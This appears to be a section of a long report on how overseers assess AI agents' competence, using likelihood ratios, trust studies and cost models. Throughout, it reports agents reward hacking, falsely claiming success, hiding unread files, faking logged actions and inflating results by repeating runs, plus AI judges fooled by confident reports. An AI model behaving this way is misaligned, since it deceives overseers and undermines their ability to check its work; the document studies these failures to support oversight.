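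The experiment also shows how readily people trust a label. Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random, so they conveyed nothing about the products. Participants also didn't know how the seven criteria combined into one colour. Products without a label got about the same ratings as those with a yellow label. People with no information seem to assume that an AI product is middling, which could be too generous or too harsh.

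### How well a name predicts a model

Even an overseer with no loyalties can rely too much on a company's name, because models from the same company can behave very differently from one another. The security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

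An overseer who assumed that Gemini 4 Neon cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash would have been wrong by about 55 percentage points. At these rates, an agent with 50 chances to cheat in a week would cheat about 4 times if it ran on one model and 31 times if it ran on the other. Real work may offer fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but the difference would still matter to anyone choosing between the two models.

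The company name was a better guide in other cases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, led by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8 per cent.

A company's ranking can also depend on the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers got past them 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. Someone could therefore use the same tracker to call Google's models among the safest or the least safe.

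Results from CheatBench, a test of cheating by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, partly match Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest probability of cheating, at 11 per cent, and that Grok's was 78 per cent. Grok 4.7 also did badly in Gray Swan's test, cheating in 50.9 per cent of runs. But OpenAI came first in Gray Swan's test, while the second-best model on CheatBench was Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent, so any OpenAI model included there did no better than that. The tests use different tasks and may have covered different versions. IT Brew also gives a single figure of 75 per cent for "Gemini", which would badly mislead a reader who applied it to every Gemini model.

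Still, companies differ in how they test their models and what they disclose. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' tests for dangerous capabilities. It recorded, for example, that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the version of the model it released, but didn't test for chemical risks. Practices like these often carry over from one model to the next, so an overseer can learn something from a company's name about a model that no outsider has tested yet.

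This information concerns how carefully a company looked for problems, and a careful company's model can still be bad at a task. Openness can also make a company look worse than a secretive rival. An overseer who only counted bad news would trust OpenAI less for admitting that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and would prefer a company that had published nothing. Testing practices can also change. The Future of Life Institute's comparison covers models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an overseer choosing an agent at the end of 2026 would need to check whether each company still tests the same way.

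## When signs of effort or success are good evidence

A company's name, a busy log and a run of finished tasks can all be evidence about an agent's competence, but some are much stronger evidence than others. A sign is informative only if competent and weak agents show it at different rates. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of seeing the sign if the agent is competent by the probability of seeing it if the agent is weak. If the ratio is 1, the sign is useless as evidence, even if it looks impressive.

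Suppose an agent succeeds on either 90 or 70 per cent of tasks, and an overseer starts out 70 per cent sure that it is the better kind. The odds are then 70 to 30, or about 2.33 to 1. To take account of a new sign, the overseer multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If an agent has a 70 per cent chance of being good, and 90 per cent of good agents and 85 per cent of weak ones show visible effort, such as pages of working, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06. Seeing that effort therefore raises the probability that the agent is good to only about 71 per cent, or odds of 2.47 to 1. The table gives the same calculation for two other signs, each with the same starting probability.

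| Sign | Probability if good | Probability if weak | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effort | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 71% |
| 18 successes in 20 tested tasks | 29% | 3% | 10.2 | 96% |
| Long work on an easy task | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 48% |

Visible effort hardly matters here because weak agents show it almost as often as good ones. Test results matter a great deal, especially failures. One success would raise the overseer's confidence that the agent is good from 70 to 75 per cent, but one failure would lower it from 70 to 44 per cent, because weak agents fail three times as often as good ones.

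When an overseer sees visible effort on 20 tasks in a row, the later sightings probably add almost no evidence, because an agent that shows its working once probably does so every time. If each sighting were independent of the others, the small increases in confidence would add up to about 88 per cent. Test results have a milder version of this problem, since results from 20 nearly identical tasks are weaker evidence than results from 20 varied ones.

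### Long runs and hard tasks

The table's figures for effort are invented. An overseer would have to find the real ones by comparing successful and failed runs, and that comparison can mislead. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), one of several works that treat length as a mark of failure, reported that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 per cent longer than their successful ones.

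 Hard tasks take longer, though, and they also fail more often.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 programming tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent depending on the agent. But when they compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took slightly more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6 for the unsuccessful ones. A long run may therefore give an overseer better evidence about the task than about the agent.

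This is a reason for caution about the last row of the table. Taking a long time on an easy task counts against an agent only if good agents usually finish such tasks quickly. An agent that checks everything may take many steps even on easy tasks. Participants in the experiments by Efendić and colleagues were right to consider how hard a task was, but an overseer also needs to know how long good agents take on it.

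### What effort can reveal

The number of steps an agent takes doesn't show what it did in them. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that tried to fix the same bug, one in 37 steps and the other in 36. The first, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, read the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and succeeded. The second, running on GPT-4, edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

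Across the 19 agents, those that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), as did those that spent more of their steps checking their work (0.50). An overseer can see within about ten steps whether an agent reads first, long before there is a result to judge. This is probably the best argument for paying attention to effort, because some kinds of effort can show care.

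The correlations don't prove that reading the code first makes an agent succeed, because stronger models may also have better habits. Reading first can still be good evidence of competence even if it doesn't cause success, but it is much weaker evidence when an overseer has ordered it, since a weak agent can follow that order too. The correlations also have exceptions, such as one agent that solved 78 per cent of the tasks with almost no checking.

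Signs of effort are also useful evidence when nobody can check the results yet, as when an employer hires a stranger. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the website Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, applicants who tailored their proposals to the job had usually put more effort into them, and were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250.

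Galdin and Silbert explain this with the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling. Able workers need less effort than weak ones to write a good proposal, so they find it worthwhile to write better proposals. Employers can therefore infer ability, which they can't see, from the proposal.

### Inability and omission

Signs of effort can also help an overseer decide what to do about a failure. An agent may fail because it can't do the task or because it isn't trying, meaning that it skips steps it could have taken. Not trying in this sense needn't involve laziness or any other feeling.

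Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model could handle the full text of the files at once. Yet in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread, even though the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it.

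The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 per cent of the time when they hadn't. An overseer could deal with incomplete reading by splitting the job into smaller parts, or by refusing a review until the log shows that the agent has opened every file. Smyth and colleagues required six models to hand parts of the review to other agents, which increased the share of complete reviews in both the Claude and GPT families.

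Mehtiyev and Assunção found a clearer case of inability. None of the 19 agents solved any of 12 tasks that looked easy. Each task needed at most ten changes to a single file, and human annotators had expected each to take less than an hour. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, but they usually tried to fix the problem in the wrong part of the program.

In one case, a plotting program doubled an image's resolution for sharper screens and then saved the doubled resolution. Each time someone saved and reopened the image, the resolution doubled again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent took 61 steps and edited four files to try to stop the doubling. The correct fix was three lines that saved the original resolution.

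Telling this agent to work harder would probably have produced more edits in the wrong place. A stronger model, a hint about where to make the change or a human programmer would be more likely to help. An overseer who can't tell why an agent failed can run it again, listing the steps it missed and requiring it to take them. If it then succeeds, it probably failed the first time because it skipped those steps, but if it takes every step and still fails, it more likely lacks the ability.

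The distinction matters less when deciding whether to rely on the agent as it is. An agent that usually doesn't read every file will miss defects whether or not it could read them all.

### When effort becomes cheap

The hiring example also shows how a sign of effort can stop being good evidence. Once applicants could use language models, tailored proposals no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if employers learned nothing from proposals, they would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often.

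Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailoring a cover letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent after an AI tool for writing cover letters was introduced. Employers turned instead to applicants' work histories, which are harder to produce on demand.

A weak AI agent has always been able to produce fifty extra steps, a long pause or a page of assurances about as easily as a good one. In the worked example, if weak agents showed visible effort 90 per cent of the time instead of 85, the overseer could not use it to tell them from good agents. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) both found that a model's visible reasoning can also differ from the work it does.

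A log of the files an agent opened is better evidence, because the agent normally has to open a file to create the entry. But the log can be false if the agent can alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked actions. An overseer should therefore keep the log where the agent can't change it.

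### What agents report about their own work

The easiest sign of success for an agent to give is its own statement that it has finished. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable this sign was for an agent that operated a computer through its screen. The agent completed 290 of 361 tasks and claimed success at the end of 267 of those 290 runs. It also claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures, and it never reported failing.

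The agent's claim of success has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, here comparing successful runs with failed ones rather than good agents with weak ones. Someone who knew only the agent's overall record would give a run an 80.3 per cent chance of having succeeded, and should raise this to 80.7 per cent after hearing the claim.

The agent's working notes were better evidence of whether a run had succeeded than its final claim. Phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles" appeared in 83 per cent of failed runs and 45 per cent of successful ones. Runs without any such phrase succeeded 93 per cent of the time, while runs with at least one succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long as successful ones, which gave these phrases more chances to appear.

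Reports of file reviews had a similar weakness. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, when agents hadn't opened every file, 52.8 per cent of their reports falsely claimed a complete review and another 27.5 per cent didn't mention the gap. Before reading a report, an overseer would give a review a 32 per cent chance of being complete. A report that mentioned no gap would raise this only to 37 per cent, even if every complete review came with an accurate report.

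An admission that some files remain unread is much stronger evidence, since an agent has little reason to invent one. But it is evidence of honesty, and the work may still be poor. Reviews with such an admission missed 77 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 58 per cent for reviews falsely presented as complete. Even when required to delegate, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of the delegated reviews that remained incomplete, depending on which of the six models was used.

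Smyth and colleagues chose demanding reviews to bring out this behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for simpler jobs. Evidence from ordinary work is less extreme but still worrying. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them.

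In one case, a developer reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and wrote that the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back. When the developer objected, the agent found that its code was discarding every instruction meant to be run. The agent had done some real work, so a log of its edits would have supported its false claim. When a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, the user had to send an average of 4.3 more messages to sort it out.

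Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents in simulated customer service. The agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of the airline tasks they failed and 48 per cent of the retail tasks they failed. In telecom, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem was fixed, they did so in 3 per cent of failed tasks. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the chance to check may not explain the whole difference.

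Giving the transcripts to another AI model didn't solve the problem in Advani's tests. Given one false success and one real one, the best AI judge would have told them apart about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. When they were given only a list of the agent's actions, they treated longer and more complex lists as a sign of success, much as people do when using the effort heuristic.

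Newer models can do better if they compare a report with the record of the work. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that looked for common kinds of false claim. It scored 93 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. The same model scored about 80 when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

The worked example shows that an overseer learns less from an agent's reports than from checking its work. Suppose both kinds of agent report all their successes correctly but also report 90 per cent of their failures as successes. Twenty reported successes in 20 tasks would then raise the overseer's confidence from 70 to only 78 per cent. Checking all 20 and finding them sound would raise it to 99.7 per cent.

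### Successes that mislead

A higher score may not be enough evidence that an agent has succeeded. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents had to invent a new way of training AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen.

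Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after the researchers accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both agents still wrote reports implying they had succeeded.

Fable 5 and Sol had both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost two points above the mean. Transcripts showed that both agents recognised this would inflate their results. In their reports, Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also described their methods in detail, although the methods did little and drew on existing work that the agents barely acknowledged.

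The reports contained few outright falsehoods, so checking them sentence by sentence would have missed much of the problem. An overseer would have needed to ask how many runs the agent had made and then test the method again on new runs. Models that cheat on tests call for similar checks, because a high score could come from a loophole.

Leaving out doubtful successes can also leave too little evidence. Buntz reports that when METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, it estimated that the model could handle tasks 71 hours long, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

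Even a real success may result more from the overseer's choices than from the agent's performance. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) analysed simulated missions in which a robot scouted buildings and advised participants whether to wear protective gear. Each version of the robot gave everyone the same sequence of good and bad advice, so differences in results between people with the same version came from their own choices. In one dataset of 199 people, those who made better choices rated the robot higher on benevolence and integrity.

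An overseer who corrects an agent's drafts before sending them to clients could make the same mistake when the clients are pleased. To judge the agent, the overseer should record how many drafts needed no correction.

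## How accurately people learn an agent's competence

An overseer who checks an agent's work still has to predict from its past successes and failures how it will do on the next task. Early research on automation suggests that people at least adjust their trust in the right direction. Xie and colleagues report that Muir found operators trusted automation more when it was more reliable, and relied more on automation they trusted.

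Trust can rise with an agent's reliability and still be badly calibrated. Suppose an overseer expects a 95 per cent success rate from an agent that achieves 90 per cent, and 85 per cent from one that achieves 60 per cent. The overseer ranks the two agents correctly but overrates the weaker one by 25 percentage points.

Reliance also depends on how good people think they are at the task. Lee and Moray found that operators were more likely to rely on a machine if their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. An overseer who judges an agent's competence correctly can therefore still use it badly. If the agent gets 80 per cent of tasks right, an overseer who would get 70 per cent right but expects to get 85 will probably do the work by hand, making 30 mistakes in 100 tasks instead of 20.

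Early experience can also mislead by chance. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of succeeding at six or fewer of its first ten tasks, and about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding at all ten. So one overseer might stop using the agent early, while another might stop checking its work.

### After a visible error

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with a bonus that depended on the accuracy of whichever they chose. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

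A steep loss of trust after an error can be rational, since one failure can be much stronger evidence than one success. But every forecaster makes errors, so the choice between two forecasters should depend on which makes fewer. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts could make that comparison, and many still chose the less accurate source.

Distrust of an agent after one bad error is hard to unlearn, because an overseer who stops using the agent gets no further results that could change their mind. An overseer who trusts an agent too much keeps using it and will probably see more failures.

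Later researchers questioned whether people distrust algorithms in general. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) trace that idea partly to anecdotes, such as the scepticism of experts in the 1950s that a simple formula could predict better than they did. In their experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is compatible with the finding of Dietvorst and colleagues, because people could prefer an algorithm's advice at first and turn against it after watching it fail.

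It's less clear that people forgive machines less than they forgive humans. De Visser's number-guessing experiment suggested that they do, because they expect machines to be nearly perfect, an expectation psychologists call the "perfect automation schema". *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reported a different result.

The participants did a simulated medical X-ray task online with help from a support agent. The researchers told some of them that the agent was an AI, others that it was a human expert, and the rest that it was a human novice. For everyone, the support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again.

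Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least, and they ranked the three in the same order for reliability. Trust grew while the support was perfect, fell when the support contained mistakes and recovered afterwards. Forgiveness after the failures didn't differ between the three, so participants didn't seem to hold mistakes against the AI more than against a human.

The recovery matters to an overseer because it means people can regain trust in an agent that has improved if they keep using it. Participants in this experiment kept receiving help after the errors, but someone who can switch to another source, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could, may never see the improvement.

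The experiment also shows that asking whether people trust machines more than humans makes little sense without specifying which humans. An overseer might reasonably expect more of an AI than of a trainee but less than of a specialist. Researchers could therefore find a preference for or against machines, depending on which human they use for comparison.

### The same performance from a human and a machine

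In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) compared an artificial agent with a person described only as another participant. In their first experiment, 113 people watched each agent choose which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. The same statistical rules generated both agents' choices and response times, using data from people who had done the task.

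After each choice, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident the agent seemed. They gave the robot 54 on average and the person 46. At the end, they rated the robot as more competent (a standardised difference of 0.70) and more trustworthy (0.33).

In that experiment, the robot behaved like a human. In the second, with 109 people, both agents behaved like a machine. Their accuracy came from a neural network trained on the task, and they answered in about a quarter of a second with very little variation. The gap in rated competence hardly changed, at 0.64. People seem to think a machine is more competent even when it behaves like a human, and they didn't rate a human who behaved like a machine as highly.

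Colombatto and Fleming varied the task and the description in further experiments. A positive number in the table means participants rated the artificial agent as more competent than the human.

| What the agents did | Artificial agent | Gap in rated competence |
|---|---|---|
| Spotted a pattern, with human-like behaviour | Robot | 0.70 |
| Spotted a pattern, with machine-like behaviour | Robot | 0.64 |
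| Spotted a pattern, with machine-like behaviour | Computer algorithm | 0.83 |
| Compared the populations of two countries | Computer algorithm | 0.63 |
| Gave advice on spotting a pattern | Computer algorithm | 0.50 |
| Named the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | −0.10 |

The last difference was not statistically significant. People apparently expect machines to be better than other people at spotting patterns and knowing facts, but not at reading emotions.

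In the advice experiment, participants made their own choice first and could change it after hearing the agent's choice. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched about 30 per cent of the time overall, and more often if they thought the advice came from an algorithm. Participants' higher opinion of algorithms therefore affected their reliance on advice as well as their ratings, although both sources gave equally good advice.

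However, nobody told the participants whether the agent's choices were right. They could check the images, but the researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that each participant got only about 60 to 75 per cent right. When accuracy is this hard to judge, it's reasonable to rely on a belief about what machines are good at. Participants were wrong about these agents, but their general belief may be sound, since computers are good at many visual tasks.

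The gap in perceived confidence narrowed as participants watched more choices. Experience may have partly corrected the initial belief. But participants also received regular feedback on how closely their ratings matched the agent's actual confidence, and this feedback could explain the change.

A final experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the gap. Its 57 participants saw two algorithms do the pattern task with feedback, one getting 79 per cent right and the other 54 per cent. Both algorithms then got 65 per cent right without feedback. Participants still judged the previously better algorithm more confident, at 59 against 55, and rated it more competent at the end. Colombatto and Fleming conclude that prior beliefs about accuracy shape how people see later behaviour.

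The rating of competence may have been justified, since the better algorithm had been right about 72 per cent of the time over both phases and the other about 60. An agent's earlier results give an overseer good evidence unless the agent has changed since. AI agents often have, because companies regularly replace the underlying model.

Other research finds the opposite preference. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, studied risk assessments of the kind used in banking, medicine and law enforcement. People thought identical assessments were less fair and trustworthy if an algorithm had supposedly made them. Deciding whether someone is a bad risk involves fairness as well as accuracy, and people may want a human to take responsibility for it. The two results differ partly because what people expect of machines depends on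 the job.

It may also matter which human the AI is compared with. "Another participant" is closer to the novice in the X-ray experiment than to the expert, and people rated the AI higher than either the participant or the novice. But this can't explain every result. In the drone experiment by Xie and colleagues, participants who believed another player was controlling the drone reported more trust than those who believed a robot was, although they didn't always hand over control more often.

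### Time to think

More time might help people who have trouble judging an agent's performance. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* by varying how quickly an algorithm answered. Participants did simple visual recognition tasks, online or in person, each with advice from either a good or a bad algorithm.

Participants followed the good algorithm more when it answered slowly, and the bad one somewhat less. The delay therefore seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad. Merely making the algorithms look diligent should have increased reliance on both, and making them look faulty should have reduced it. Unfortunately, the change was smaller for the bad algorithm, and following bad advice is often the more harmful mistake.

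Interviews with the in-person participants support this explanation. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, reports that they often used the wait to think about the task and to compare how they had reached their estimate with how the algorithm might have reached its own. A pause can therefore help an overseer whether or not the overseer takes it as a sign of the machine's effort.

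The slow forecasts studied by Efendić and colleagues had no such benefit, probably because of the task. People looking at a picture can form their own estimate and compare it with the algorithm's, but people waiting for a prediction about next Saturday's football have little to work out, so they're more likely to wonder why the machine is slow.

*Worth the Wait?* cites decades of research showing that long and unpredictable waits slow people down and frustrate them. Park and colleagues suggest that slowing an algorithm may be worthwhile for weighty decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole, but not in a word processor.

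People also don't always think about the task while they wait. Developers who use AI agents told the evaluator METR that they often worked on something unrelated until the agent had finished. An overseer who returns to a finished report after an hour of other work may not have used any of that time to form an independent view. Asking the overseer to write down an estimate before seeing the agent's answer might help more than a delay, though Park and colleagues didn't test that.

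### Believed and measured gains

METR has tested how well people judge AI's usefulness in their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source software projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and measured the change in time:

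S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI.

Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate. Economists predicted a cut of 39 per cent and machine learning researchers a cut of 38 per cent. Neither group had done the tasks, but even the developers barely changed their minds after doing them.

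The developers had also reported the times themselves, so they had the information needed to correct the mistake. But each developer had only about 15 tasks, split between the two conditions, and the tasks varied a lot in length. Nobody did the same task twice. A developer who finished a task with AI in two hours had to estimate how long it would have taken without AI, and most seem to have overestimated.

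Judging whether an agent's answer is right is easier than judging whether a person performs better with the agent than alone. Overseers often have to make the second judgement, because an agent that does good work may still take more time to instruct and correct than it saves.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's trial with an experiment on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, in which freelance developers all wrote the same simple web server. Those with Copilot were 56 per cent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 per cent. In both experiments, people thought AI had sped them up moderately, when it had slowed one group down and sped the other up a lot. Neither group estimated the effect accurately, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show that people's estimates always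 lean towards a moderate gain.

The tools in the first METR trial are now old. Developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR began another experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more people, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). A minus sign in the table means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Tools from | Change in time | Margin of error |
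|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures point to a gain from AI, but both margins of error include zero. METR thinks the figures understate the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided listing tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to work without AI.

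This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI helps with. Some evidence supports this, although the first trial might raise doubts. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), AI saved about 12 per cent of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and about 5 per cent on others. So people may overestimate the total benefit but still know roughly which tasks benefit most. An overseer's choice of tasks for an agent could then be more reliable than their estimate of how much it helps.

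People now estimate that AI makes them much more productive. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and their median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour instead of a week building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs.

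Much of this gain could be real because the models are newer, but METR has doubts about the size of the estimates. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the value.

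Measures of output also have problems. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, based on Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In July, METR (2026) still considered it very difficult to measure the effect accurately in an experiment. Overseers can't look up how much a current agent helps them, and their own impression is weak evidence.

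### One agent, many success rates

Even an accurate overall estimate can mislead if an agent is much better at some jobs than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update published in November, estimates how often coding agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate in October was 46 per cent, with rates for particular kinds of work ranging from 25 to 79 per cent. The table combines figures from the update with two from a Russian news report on it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

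| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Suppose an overseer gives an agent 100 monitoring jobs and 100 jobs writing code that runs models. Each success saves an hour and each failure wastes one. The agent succeeds 52 per cent of the time overall, so an overseer who knows only that figure would assign it both kinds of job and save 8 hours. Assigning it only the monitoring jobs would save 58 hours, because the coding jobs lose 50.

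The overall rate also changes when the mix of tasks does. The same agent would succeed 68 per cent of the time if 80 per cent of its jobs were monitoring, but 36 per cent of the time if only 20 per cent were. An overseer who sees the rate rise could think the agent has improved when people have only started giving it easier work. OpenAI warns that its figures may have this problem, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models got better.

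The estimates also depend on what counts as a success. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI system to classify outcomes and left uncertain ones out of the published rates. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain, the published rate would be 67 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 80 per cent. The report also counted tasks as successes when a person had stepped in, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. An overseer should know what a figure counts as success before using it to decide how closely to watch an agent.

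TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The outcome of a monitoring job is probably easier to classify than that of a large piece of code, so the rates may not be equally reliable either.

Participants in the drone experiment appeared to apply their views of the drone's capability and its intentions separately when judging new tasks, instead of applying one level of trust to everything. After the search task, Xie and colleagues asked them whether they would let the drone make maps or fight fires. Mapping needed the same photography skill but had a different aim, while firefighting involved a similar choice about risk but needed a different skill.

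A view of an agent's capability at one task carries over to another only if both tasks need the same ability. OpenAI's agents were more than twice as successful at monitoring training runs as at launching them, although the two tasks sound closely related and a person who can do one can often do the other. Colombatto and Fleming found that people expect machines to be strong on facts and patterns and no better than humans on emotions, but those expectations wouldn't help an overseer predict this difference.

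Keeping a separate record for each kind of task solves that problem but leaves fewer results in each record. With 100 checked results, an overseer can estimate a success rate of around 80 per cent to within about 8 points. Splitting the results evenly among five kinds of task increases the margin to about 18 points. The overseer could then distinguish the success rate for monitoring (79 per cent) from the rate for writing code that runs models (25 per cent), but not from the rate for answering technical questions (72 per cent).

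## Deciding whether to keep an agent in use

An overseer with a good estimate of an agent's success rate still has to decide what to let the agent do. The main options are to let it act alone, let it act under review, or stop using it. The choice also depends on how much damage errors do and how many of them a reviewer catches, so a trust rating on a scale from 1 to 7 doesn't show which option someone would choose.

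Suppose a success is worth 10 and an error that nobody catches costs 60. Review costs 4 per task and catches 80 per cent of errors, and a caught error does no further harm. Stopping is worth 0. If the agent gets a share p of its tasks right, the average value of a task is:

acting alone: 10p − 60(1 − p) = 70p − 60

under review: 10p − 12(1 − p) − 4 = 22p − 16

The 60 falls to 12 under review because only one error in five gets through.

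| Success rate | Acting alone | Under review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +6.5 | +4.9 | Let it act alone |
| 90% | +3.0 | +3.8 | Review |
| 80% | −4.0 | +1.6 | Review |
| 70% | −11.0 | −0.6 | Stop |

Review costs 4 per task and saves an average of 48 per error, so it is worthwhile if the agent fails more than one task in twelve. Letting the agent act alone is therefore best when it succeeds on more than about 92 per cent of tasks. Below about 73 per cent, even reviewed work loses value, and the overseer should stop using the agent.

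These thresholds depend heavily on the costs. If an uncaught error costs only 10, the agent should act alone whenever it succeeds more than half the time, and review is never worthwhile. If a person could do the same tasks for an average gain of 2, the agent would need to succeed about 82 per cent of the time to be worth keeping in use with review.

Suppose an overseer believes that a favoured agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 80 per cent. The overseer expects to gain 6.5 per task without review and 4.9 with it, and so drops the review. Over 100 tasks, the overseer expects to gain 650 but actually loses 400, whereas keeping the review would have gained 160.

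### How a bias changes the choice

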